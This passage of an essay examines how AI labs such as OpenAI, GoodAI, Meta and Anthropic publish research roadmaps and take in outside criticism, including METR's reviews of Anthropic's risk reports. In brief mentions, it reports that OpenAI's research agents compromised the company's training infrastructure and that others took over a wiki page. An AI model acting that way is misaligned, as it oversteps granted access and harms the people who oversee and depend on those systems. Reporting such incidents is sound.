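The word "intern" was open to interpretation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quoted Pachocki's warning that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", which ruled out one misunderstanding but did not define what the system had to do. He was more specific in a March 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, describing an intern as a system that can be given tasks that would take a person a few days, according to an excerpt in DrWeb's Domain's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026). OpenAI therefore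 had a public definition six months before the deadline and could not simply choose one to fit its results.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that, by its own measurements, the company had reached the goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The agents had become more successful at the tasks researchers gave them, but in the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

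The interventions are consistent with a claim about work "under human direction", but they leave it unclear how well the agents handled tasks lasting several days, which are presumably harder. Outsiders could not check this, because OpenAI owned the data and used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, defined it, measured it and graded its own work. OpenAI could have had the definition tested independently by letting an outside group choose, say, 50 tasks lasting two or three days and judge the results.

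OpenAI kept reporting after it declared success, publishing a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. Citing the follow-up, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI probably would not have published the last figure if it had only wanted to announce that it had met its goal.

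OpenAI has kept its March 2028 date but changed the goal. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by then AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction of our research", working "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* read this as OpenAI backing away from fully autonomous research, and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. In September the company was again aiming for "an automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but under human supervision. If OpenAI has a system in 2028 that does half of its research with people checking every step, it could claim success under the June wording, while a critic could quote the livestream and call it a failure.

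The public commitment made it easy to see that OpenAI had changed its goal, since anyone could compare the June text with what Pachocki had said in October, but it did not prevent the change. Such a commitment may not be able to do more, and asking for much more would be unwise. Two days after the livestream, a speaker at an OpenAI Forum event said that discovery does not follow a fixed roadmap and that the company's current work might look different in three months. A laboratory that kept to a bad plan to avoid embarrassment would be worse off than if it had never published the plan. A laboratory could instead commit to reporting, on a fixed date, what happened to each item in its plan, what it changed and why.

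### Winning trust

Rosa and Feyereisl connected trust mainly with their futuristic roadmap, which covers safety and society. They called it a "statement of openness and transparency" and hoped it would build trust among AI researchers. But GoodAI did not put that roadmap out for review with the others, so readers could not read it in November 2016.

In principle, publishing a plan can build trust among people who worry about what a laboratory might do. This requires that the plan cover the things they worry about, that the laboratory follow it, and that people outside can see that it does. Readers learn very little from a list of skills for an AI about what the laboratory will do if the AI behaves badly.

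In its September report, OpenAI disclosed that in July it had temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It hoped such reports would encourage a norm of public disclosure. But two days later, Fortune (2026) reported new evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had not disclosed. Readers who learn of one undisclosed incident will wonder whether there are others, and will give the company less credit for the incidents it did disclose.

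Disclosure builds trust only if readers believe that the laboratory would also have told them bad news. Publishing a draft with its weaknesses left in helps a little, because the laboratory has shown that it is willing to look bad. GoodAI also favored openness because it thought research by a community might help prevent a monopoly on AI. Some researchers worry that openness could feed an AI race instead.

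### Publicity or a request for criticism

A sceptic could give a simpler explanation: a draft roadmap takes little effort to release, gets a company into the news and impresses possible recruits and investors. It also shows when the company described an idea. If another laboratory later built AGI by gradual learning, GoodAI could point out that it had described the approach in November 2016. Rosa and Feyereisl wanted their framework to serve as an "external research trace". They probably meant a record of how their thinking developed, but it would also support a claim that they had the idea first.

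Some details of the 2016 release fit this reading. One of its stated goals was to persuade others, and people who want to persuade aren't necessarily looking for objections. The framework's opening pages already list two future versions, one with more illustrations and one with more mathematics and proofs, both of which GoodAI could have produced without outside feedback.

Other details make publicity or a claim to priority seem less likely as the motive. A company that wanted only publicity would have little reason to print several pages of doubts about its own approach. Rosa was funding the laboratory himself, so he had less need than most founders to impress investors. The framework also cites a lot of earlier work on learning in stages, which would be odd if it were meant to show that Rosa and Feyereisl had the idea first, although they do call Mikolov's learning environment "significantly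 more limited" than theirs.

A laboratory can enjoy the publicity and still read the comments it receives. An invitation to comment is weak evidence that it wants criticism, because a laboratory seeking only publicity could issue one too. Stronger evidence would be something that such a laboratory is unlikely to do. To take an invented example, suppose a reader is undecided, and guesses that 90% of laboratories that want criticism provide an email address, but so do 80% of those that want only publicity. Seeing an address should raise the reader's confidence that the request is genuine only from 50% to 53%. If half of the sincere laboratories later publish a list of changes with the critics' names, and only 5% of the others do, seeing such a list should raise that confidence from 50% to 91%.

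Better evidence would include questions about decisions the laboratory has not yet made, copies sent to people known to disagree with it, and hostile comments published with replies. The strongest would be a sacrifice, such as dropping an announced project because a reader had shown that it would not work. On the day of the release, GoodAI had provided an email address, a general request for views and a promise to explain unclear passages better in the next edition. The promise was the most useful of these, because a reader who had complained about a passage could check whether it had changed in the next edition.

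OpenAI's livestream was closer to an announcement than a consultation. Altman and Pachocki presented their research goals but did not ask anyone to help correct them. OpenAI answered viewers' questions, starting with those that had the most votes, but many were about access to an older chatbot model and a planned "adult mode".

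## Open invitations to comment

Anyone who runs an open call has to decide where readers should send their comments and who else can see them. Email lets cautious critics write privately, but only the laboratory knows what it received. In a public thread, everyone can see the objections and whether the authors answered them, though some people won't criticise a colleague publicly.

Readers could comment on GoodAI's roadmap by email or in the thread under the blog post where Rosa gave the address. He called the roadmap a "living document" that GoodAI would update as it worked towards the milestones, but there was no deadline, so readers couldn't tell when the company would next reconsider a particular item.

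The thread has four entries. Besides his question about the mirroring of humans, Lukas Sekerak asked whether GoodAI was cooperating with OpenAI, and the thread has no answer to either question. A physics student who made videos about AI projects as a hobby asked whether Brain Simulator would remain free for early users, and was told it would. The last writer asked about the project's end goal, and guessed that an AI as smart as an ape would grow more intelligent in proportion to its processing power.

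None of these three readers pointed out a mistake in the framework or the roadmap. Sekerak came closest to reviewing the draft, since GoodAI would have had to explain an item in it to answer him. Rosa also wrote about his computer games on the blog, so many of its readers were probably players rather than AI researchers.

Researchers may well have preferred to respond by email. GoodAI never published the emails it received, so the total number of responses is unknown. It could have avoided this by posting a count and a list of the main objections, without names.

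### Yann LeCun's working document

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked for comments on a plan for human-level AI. As a Turing Award winner, he could expect far more expert readers than GoodAI. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlined the plan in February. Meta AI said it usually shared research once it was complete, but was previewing this vision in the hope of spurring discussion and collaboration. It also promised a position paper.

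LeCun showed a draft of *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* to MIT Technology Review before posting version 0.9.2, dated 27 June 2022, on OpenReview. Conferences use this website to publish papers with their reviews, and readers can add comments. In 2012, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), partly to try a more public way of judging papers, as KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* recounts.

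In an interview for ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, LeCun called the paper a "working document" and said he was waiting for comments, suggestions and perhaps additional references before producing a revised version. He also wanted to persuade readers, because he thought some of his colleagues' ideas about reaching human-level AI were misdirected and, at 62, he felt that time was running out.

LeCun proposes that a machine should learn a "world model", an internal picture of how the world works, mostly by watching. It would use this model to predict the results of possible actions and choose the best one. The central part of the plan is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA turns successive parts of a video into compact descriptions and predicts the second description from the first, rather than predicting every pixel. A self-driving car could then predict where other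 cars will go without wasting effort on the leaves moving beside the road.

If a JEPA gives every video the same blank description, its predictions are always correct but useless, a failure researchers call collapse. LeCun wants to prevent this by making each description carry as much information as possible about the video, but he told ZDNET that nobody knows how to measure that amount exactly. One of his group's methods removes the correlations between the numbers in a description, on the assumption that uncorrelated numbers carry separate information. But LeCun pointed out that pairs of numbers lying along a spiral may be uncorrelated even though a single quantity, the position on the spiral, determines both. A statistician with a better measure could have helped him without accepting the rest of the plan.

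An early reader counted about a dozen comments on the OpenReview page. The best known came in July 2022 from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, who complained that LeCun had repeated work from 1990 to 2015 without citing it. LeCun had asked for more references, and Schmidhuber's response listed 160 by Schmidhuber's own count. According to DeSegur's *The Eighty-Year Argument*, LeCun replied on the site that he did not want a "sterile dispute" about who had invented what. He pointed to even older work by other people on using neural networks to model the world.

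Schmidhuber and LeCun also disagreed about what LeCun was claiming. LeCun told ZDNET that he claimed no priority for most of the paper, and that the main work Schmidhuber wanted him to cite contained none of the paper's main ideas. In a rebuttal that ZDNET added to the interview, Schmidhuber answered that he had named several works, and that LeCun himself had listed his "main original contributions".

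The references may have had some technical value, apart from the question of credit. In March 2026, Schmidhuber argued that JEPA was "essentially identical" to a system he had published in 1992 with Daniel Prelinger. In that system, each of two networks describes its own input, and training makes one description predictable from the other. DeSegur, who compared the two designs on a personal blog, agrees that they follow the same pattern and notes that the older paper already dealt with collapse, a problem LeCun had called unsolved. It is less clear that the paper would have helped him, because Schmidhuber and Prelinger had tried their method only on very small networks. LeCun could have cited the paper and explained in a paragraph why its solution was not enough.

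LeCun's view of ideas probably made such a revision less likely. In April 2026 he wrote on LinkedIn that "Ideas are a dime a dozen" and that what matters is showing how to make them work. He had said much the same to Analytics India Magazine after the original dispute. Most comments on a research plan are ideas that nobody has made to work, so an author who holds this view will give them little weight. LeCun had changed his mind before because of experiments. He told ZDNET that he used to favour systems that predict the missing parts of an image or video in full, but gave them up after attempts to train image systems this way failed.

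Four years later, the promised revision had apparently not appeared. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a March paper that LeCun co-wrote, still cites version 0.9, and *Einstein World Models* (2026), from June, cites version 0.9.2 with its original date. Researchers often copy old references, so this is not proof, but LeCun would presumably have cited a newer version of his own paper if he had written one. He was still pursuing the plan through experiments, since *LeWorldModel* presents a JEPA that learns to predict the results of actions.

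Some reactions appeared outside the OpenReview page. In a short philosophical essay, *Bold because humble, humble because bold* (2022), Giovanni Landi welcomed LeCun's ambition to equal human intelligence but pointed out that LeCun had not yet solved anything. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of LeCun, responded to the ZDNET interview on his own site. In *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (2022), he listed seven points he said he had made first, most of them in a 2018 paper that LeCun had called "mostly wrong".

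LeCun told ZDNET that Marcus had never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI. Marcus replied with a list of five, which ZDNET added to the interview. A less famous researcher who read it might reasonably have decided not to comment on the draft.

On 29 June 2022, two days after the date on LeCun's draft, Schmidhuber made an open call of his own, asking a machine-learning mailing list for references and improvements to a report on the history of deep learning. In the message, *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning* (2022), he called the process "massive open online peer review". The online copy shows 106 views and no replies, but he had asked people to write to him directly, so the lack of public replies, like GoodAI's short thread, is little evidence of how much feedback he received. He thanked the many experts who had already commented, and the report was in its third version.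 Readers could answer his request in a minute by sending one missing reference, which might well be to their own work.

### How often readers comment

Measurements from biology and medicine suggest that most drafts receive no public comments. *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* (Carneiro, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) examined 52,736 preprints (papers posted before journal review) that appeared in 2020 on two large sites for biology and medicine. By 29 March 2021, 2 to 13 months after posting, only 7.3% had at least one comment.

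To find out what the commenters wrote, Carneiro and colleagues took a random sample from each site, leaving out preprints with more than 20 comments. They collected 1,921 comments on 1,037 preprints, and three people classified each comment. The median comment was 43 words long. Excluding replies, comments by the preprints' authors and unrelated remarks left 1,125 comments.

About 62% of these contained a criticism, correction or suggestion, but only 98 comments questioned a conclusion, and 12 provided new data. Outside the most heavily discussed preprints, these figures imply very roughly one comment that questions a conclusion for every 200 preprints. Carneiro and colleagues did not check whether the authors changed anything in response.

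The pandemic probably raised the numbers, since nearly two-thirds of the sampled preprints were about COVID-19. An earlier study, *Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019*, covered 1,983 preprints that had received exactly one comment. The preprints' own authors wrote 31% of these comments. Among the rest, 42% contained praise, 17% contained criticism, and 12% were full review reports with a median length of 397 words. Using comment counts to measure outside criticism therefore requires first checking who wrote the comments.

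Comments are also concentrated on a few papers. *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* ranks the COVID-19 preprints with the most comments. The first, an April 2020 study of how many people in Santa Clara County, California, had antibodies to the virus, received 582. The second received 149, and the ninth received 56. Governments were arguing that month about how far the virus had already spread, and the Santa Clara study bore on that question. The order in which an AI should learn skills, such as whether colours should come before anomaly detection, is an urgent question for few people outside the laboratory developing it.

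By these standards GoodAI's thread, with three outside contributors, was better than average, and LeCun's dozen comments were a good result. The comparison is rough, because most preprints are posted without a special appeal for comments like GoodAI's or LeCun's. On the other hand, a preprint, unlike a roadmap, usually gives specialists data to check.

### Public comments in machine learning

AI researchers have had unusually good opportunities to comment on each other's unfinished work. At ICLR in 2016, any registered user could read every submitted paper and comment on it under their own name while the official reviewers were still at work. Zachary Lipton, a PhD student who had submitted two papers, wrote in KDnuggets that the vast majority of papers received no public comments. The useful comments supplied missing references, pointed out unclear explanations or suggested further experiments,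 and some led to better drafts.

Almost ten years later, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) reported a survey of what researchers thought of such arrangements. The chairs of ICLR 2025 sent the anonymous survey to the conference's authors, reviewers and organisers, and 2,385 people completed it between 26 August and 7 September 2025. About 40% were PhD students and 25% were professors. People with strong opinions about reviewing were probably more likely to answer, so the results may not match the whole field's views.

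About 84% of respondents thought conferences should allow public comments, though more than half of these wanted them only after the conference had decided which papers to accept. Around 75% sometimes found public reviews or comments useful when reading other people's papers. But only about 30% of authors agreed that someone other than the official reviewers had helped them improve a paper, and about as many disagreed. In a 2013 survey of ICLR participants, about 60% had agreed with a similar statement.

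ICLR was only about a year old in 2013, and its participants may have known each other's work better than researchers do now. The field has also grown enormously, so anyone willing to comment has many more papers to choose from. Rao and colleagues did not test these explanations, and the two surveys did not use exactly the same wording.

Researchers were much keener on having comments than on writing them. Only 24% were comfortable commenting under their own names on papers they were not reviewing, 44% would comment only anonymously, and 32% were not comfortable commenting at all. In 2013, when ICLR required names, 45% said they commented happily, 15% commented despite some discomfort, and 40% kept their comments to themselves.

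About 30% of the survey's respondents sometimes avoided conferences that publish every submission and review, including those of rejected papers. The most common worry was that the next reviewers would see the rejection and hold it against the paper. A laboratory that publishes an early roadmap runs a similar risk, because potential partners and recruits can read the objections long after the laboratory has dealt with them.

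### Why few people write, and what has helped

Writing a useful comment on a roadmap takes time because the reader has to work through the document, understand its terms and check whether a later page already answers the objection. Few employers give credit for a good comment on a company's website.

A larger audience doesn't necessarily help, because each reader may leave the work to somebody else. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* readers have noticed the same flaw. Each gains *b* if it is corrected but loses *c* in effort by reporting it, where *c* is less than *b*. If they can't coordinate and all reason alike, each reports the flaw with a probability that makes reporting and waiting equally attractive. The chance that nobody reports it is then (*c*/*b*)<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup>. If *c* is half of *b*, the chance that somebody reports the flaw is 75% with two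 readers but only 51% with fifty.

For most people outside the laboratory, *c* is probably greater than *b*, in which case nobody writes. When readers do care, a public thread has an advantage over an inbox because they can see that nobody has reported the flaw yet, so they have less reason to assume that someone else will.

Most commenters don't get a reply. In Carneiro and colleagues' sample, preprint authors had answered about 200 of the 1,125 comments, or 18%, when the data were collected. Some comments were recent and others needed no answer, but readers who expect no reply have little reason to write a careful objection.

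Anonymity is the simplest way conferences and preprint sites have tried to get more or better comments. ICLR now lets commenters choose whether to give their names. Judging by the survey, this could raise the share of people willing to comment from 24% to 68%. But anonymity makes comments harder to weigh, because authors can't tell whether an objection comes from an expert or a rival. Lipton had feared that anonymous comments would turn into trolling, and 30 respondents to the 2025 survey complained, unprompted, about aggressive or low-quality comments. Carneiro and colleagues found only two comments that insulted the authors, so the biology and medicine sites seem to have largely avoided this problem, probably through moderation.

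ICLR's experiment with star ratings in 2016 was less successful. A rating takes a second to give, and Lipton objected that it could bias the official reviewers without offering them any argument. Some authors also asked other researchers to comment on their papers. Lipton received several such requests and declined them all because he assumed the authors wanted praise.

Organised groups produced much better comments. Carneiro and colleagues found 75 comments from journal clubs, university classes, automated screening tools and similar efforts. Their median length was 426 words, about ten times the median for the whole sample, and 74 of the 75 contained a criticism, correction or suggestion. Students assigned to review a preprint don't need to wonder whether someone else will do it, and their teacher gives them credit for the work, which the preprint's authors don't. GoodAI could have asked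 a few university seminars to review one section of the roadmap each and post their reviews in the public thread.

Organised reviewing depends on someone to keep it going. One programme, the Sinai Immunology Review Project, produced 54 of the 75 organised reviews. Without it, organised groups would have written fewer than 2% of the comments in the sample.

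## Chosen reviewers and comment periods

A laboratory can send its draft to people it has picked, or ask for comments by a fixed date, instead of waiting for volunteers. OpenAI sent a 2023 statement of its plans to chosen reviewers, and a group of American computer scientists set a deadline for comments on a 20-year roadmap in 2019. Enough of both drafts survives to show what changed before publication.

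### Nate Soares and OpenAI's plan

Sam Altman's 2023 blog post "Planning for AGI and beyond" described how OpenAI intended to approach AGI, largely by releasing weaker systems first and learning from them. Before publishing it, Altman shared a draft with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that had warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone. Soares commented on the draft, and after the post came out, he published the draft passages, his comments and the final wording together, leaving out parts of the draft at Altman's request.

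Soares commented on 23 passages. He simply agreed with nine of them, often writing just "+1". He objected to something, expressed a reservation or asked for more detail on the other 14. The table counts any change of wording, however small.

| Soares's comment | Passages | Unchanged | Changed | Too redacted to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Objection, reservation or request | 14 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

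Altman changed seven of the 11 readable passages that Soares had criticised (64%), but he also changed four of the eight that Soares had simply approved (50%). He was evidently editing the whole post, perhaps using other people's comments too. With only 19 passages, the difference could easily be chance, so a change that follows an objection doesn't prove that the objection caused it.

The new wording is better evidence, because in five of the seven passages it moves towards what Soares had written. In the clearest case, the draft argued that OpenAI often had to make progress on safety and capabilities together. Soares agreed that the two were connected, but replied that capabilities usually run far ahead, and that if the ratio between them stayed the same or improved only slightly, "we die". In the published post, Altman added that it was important to increase the ratio of safety progress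 to capability progress. The draft passage had not mentioned a ratio, so Soares probably prompted the addition. But Altman's claim is weaker than Soares's, since it doesn't specify how much the ratio has to rise.

OpenAI also changed one verb. According to the draft, releasing weaker systems would help "avoid" a situation in which the developers of AGI have only one chance to get it right. Soares doubted that it would help with the problems he expected, and suspected that OpenAI was rationalising work it enjoyed. The final version has "minimize" instead of "avoid", which makes the claim more modest but leaves OpenAI's reason for releasing its systems the same.

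Three of the four criticised passages that Altman left unchanged concern this strategy. Soares did not believe that releasing AI step by step would make the arrival of AGI much more gradual, though he made his objection somewhat easier to ignore by noting beside one of these passages that he was not trying to argue the point. He concluded that Altman had cut or reworded sentences to fit more people's views, sometimes including Soares's, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his mind on the important disagreements. The pattern of edits supports this conclusion, as those Altman accepted left the plan as it was.

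The redactions make one possible exception hard to judge. One sentence in the draft referred to an earlier OpenAI post on alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Soares commented that the post's approach basically wouldn't work unless the early systems were already very well aligned, and Altman deleted the sentence. He may have been giving up a claim about OpenAI's central safety plan or just trimming a cross-reference.

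Altman's post also called for "public consultation for major decisions" about AGI. Soares thought the sentence sounded good but was too vague, and asked for a proposal he could support or criticise. Altman published the sentence unchanged, and readers know about the objection only because Soares published it.

### METR and Anthropic's risk report

Soares had only the draft, so he could approve of its statement that OpenAI was becoming more cautious but could not check it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given some of its reviewers much more information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. It would therefore let chosen outsiders study the material and publish their conclusions.

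One of these outsiders is METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In November 2026 it reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which had come out in August. The review shows how much a chosen reviewer can find with access to a laboratory's private documents. However, a risk report assesses how dangerous a company's models are and is not a research plan, and METR's review appeared too late to change the August text.

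The part under review dealt with the risk that AI would take over research and development. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it, the company reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
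- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI doing the research, and not to something else, such as more computing power.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they worked as many hours as two and a half full-time employees and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. They read a private version of the risk report and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that their access had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

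In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold by then.

The dispute was over Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

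METR was right about this. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the speed of AI research that precisely. METR's estimate from benchmark scores, in a separate and heavily redacted assessment, ranged from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, but it gave readers the impression that the company was safely below the threshold. Nobody could have made this criticism from the public report alone, because it depended on comparing the two versions.

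Cotra notes that in the week METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones, so the announcement did not settle whether METR was right about July.

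The company's other responses were friendly but general. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, wrote in a letter to a House of Commons committee on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's separate assessment. The letter doesn't mention the wording of the August report.

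An earlier review came closer to a consultation, because Anthropic could still revise the text. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the same section of the company's February report, in which Anthropic had argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the small sample and the survey's framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

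METR published two versions of this review. The original covered the report as METR first received it, and the update covered the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explained the differences. METR (2026) had done the same in March for a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude. Without the original review, readers of the corrected report might never have learned that anything had been wrong with it.

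Anthropic's power over METR's text changed from one review to the next. For a test of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit before METR signed off. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. By November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

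The right to veto matters even if nobody uses it. Suppose a laboratory commissions ten reviews and suppresses the three harshest. The public sees the other seven, each with a truthful statement that the laboratory redacted nothing, and gets too favourable an impression. Anthropic may never have vetoed a review, but readers of the October review had to take that on trust.

### A 20-year roadmap with a closing date

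The Computing Community Consortium, an American body that helps computing researchers set long-term goals, began work on an AI roadmap in the autumn of 2018. It wanted to tell the US government which AI research to fund over the next two decades, not to plan a route to AGI. But one of the roadmap's subjects was how to combine separate AI skills in a single system, which GoodAI had also worked on.

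Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman, the president and president-elect of the main American AI association, led the project. They held three workshops in the winter, on integrated intelligence, meaningful interaction between people and machines, and "self-aware" learning, in which a system can estimate its own uncertainty. A town hall followed at the association's 2019 conference. More than a hundred people had contributed when the Computing Community Consortium's notice, *AI Research Roadmap* (2019), invited comments by 28 May on a 117-page draft. The notice linked to each chapter separately, so a specialist in one field could read just 20 or 30 pages.

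The consortium released the final version, Gil and Selman (2019), *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, on 6 August, ten weeks after the deadline. The left-hand column below draws on the notice and on the Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a web version of the introduction whose page counts match the draft's.

| Part of the roadmap | Draft | Final report |
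|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Three sections, starting with reference documents | Five sections, including the new "Why Now?" and "How to Read This Report" |
| Workshop reports | Three themes, with the findings chapter starting on page 89 | The same themes, with the findings chapter starting on page 81 |
| Research challenges | Organisations to coordinate the choice of "grand challenge" problems | Sequences of challenges that build on one another |
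| National research centres | Multi-year projects for university and industry fellows | Ten-year funding for about 100 faculty, 200 engineers and 500 students at each centre |
| Training and workforce | Five recommendations | Seven, with separate ones on ethics and policy and on the future of work |
| Existing research programmes | New spending must not replace them | The same |

Some of these differences may be smaller than they look. The notice only summarised the recommendations, so the staffing figures for the research centres could already have been in the body of the draft. In the final report, the two extra recommendations on the workforce gave more prominence to policy, law and the effects of AI on society, which the draft had already named as subjects for interdisciplinary study.

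The two texts don't show which changes came from the public comments. Either a reader or a member of the steering committee might have asked for more on ethics, for example. The consortium could have shown whether the public had any influence by publishing a one-page list of the comments and what it did about each.

The comparison shows that in May the editors could still add a recommendation, reorganise the introduction and shorten the workshop reports. The three themes stayed the same. Only an extraordinary comment could have changed them, because dozens of people had already spent the winter writing about them. Anyone who thought the consortium had chosen the wrong themes needed to say so in 2018, before the workshops and before there was a draft to read.

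### The Singapore Consensus

A much faster process produced a list of research priorities for AI safety. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met in Singapore. Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says the aim was to find areas of technical research that people broadly agree are valuable. Singapore's AI safety institute posted the list on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls it a "living document" that still welcomes views from researchers around the world.

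The organisers therefore consulted selected people first and then invited everyone else to comment, as the American roadmap's leaders had done. Unlike those leaders, they set no closing date, so their readers, like GoodAI's, were unsure when a comment would make a difference.

Later events gave the invitation more substance. Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub's *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities* announced a workshop on what was working and what was missing. Thirty-eight people signed up, and the hosts had to approve each registration. There is also a second edition, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. If a new edition came out every year, people would know roughly when to send their objections.

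A search for agreement also affects what the participants put forward. An item that 90 people mildly support will do better than one that 10 people consider essential and 30 consider a mistake. That is reasonable for governments looking for projects to fund together, but a laboratory testing its own plan has more to learn from the people who disagree about the second item.

### What each method is good for

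| | Soares and OpenAI | METR and Anthropic | 20-year roadmap | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | One known critic, and perhaps others | A small expert team | Over 100 contributors, then anyone | Over 100 participants, then anyone |
| Who had the last word | Altman, on the post and on which draft passages Soares could show | METR on its conclusions, Anthropic on confidential details | The roadmap's leaders | The organisers |
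| Speed | Finished before the post came out | Finished about three months after the report | Ten weeks from the deadline to the final report | 12 days from the meeting to publication |
| What outsiders can compare | Draft passages, comments and final text, with gaps | The public report and METR's review, but not the private report | A draft and a final report | Two editions |

Chosen reviewers can give a document far more attention than most volunteers will. METR's time at Anthropic, which also covered the separate assessment, came to about 27 person-weeks, equal to roughly 275 people each spending an afternoon. But a few experts may share the same blind spots, and the authors won't invite someone they have never heard of.

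A comment period reaches such people and lets the authors finish after a set date. It works best when many people have a stake in the document. American AI researchers had good reason to read a proposal that might decide who got federal money for 20 years. A company's list of skills for its own AI has no comparable audience, and setting a deadline is not enough to attract one.

The more thorough review methods have the disadvantage of being slow. Anthropic's August report assessed the models the company had in mid-July, and by the time METR published its review in November, Anthropic was already warning investors about its next models. A roadmap changes more slowly than a model, so a laboratory can usually wait three months for a good review of it.

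### Whether chosen reviewers are too friendly

The obvious complaint about invited review is that authors invite their friends. Reviewers who want another invitation also have a reason to be gentle. LeCun's open call, by contrast, drew a response from Schmidhuber, whom he probably would not have invited.

Soares disagreed with OpenAI's strategy and criticised something in 14 of the 23 passages, but he did so politely. Beside the sentence about OpenAI's growing caution he wrote "+1". In blunter notes he added later, he explained that he meant OpenAI ought to be more cautious, and that the company currently seemed to him "on track to get everyone killed". Altman would have badly misread the "+1" if he had taken it as approval. Soares suspected that mixing his disagreements with praise had made them look minor.

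Choosing a critic is therefore not enough. Authors can ask a reviewer directly for the strongest reason to abandon the plan, which makes it harder for the reviewer to leave it out to be polite. They can also reply to the comments before publishing. Soares had hoped for a back-and-forth but didn't get one, so both men published without testing their views against the other's answer.

METR's case is harder to judge. It took no money from Anthropic, but it depended on the company for data that no one else could provide. In both reviews of the section on automated research, METR criticized the evidence or the wording and then agreed that the risk was low. A reviewer who wanted to seem tough without doing any damage might do the same. But METR explained in May which outside evidence had persuaded it, and in November it raised the possibility that Anthropic had already crossed a line the company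 had set for itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, which at least suggests that the reviewers followed the data.

A reviewer's likely bias affects praise and criticism differently. If METR has a reason to go easy on Anthropic, its reassurance about the risk deserves less weight, but its complaint about the threshold deserves more, because METR had something to lose by complaining. Soares's objections to OpenAI's strategy were predictable, so they deserve less weight than his unexpected approval of the company's cap on shareholders' returns.

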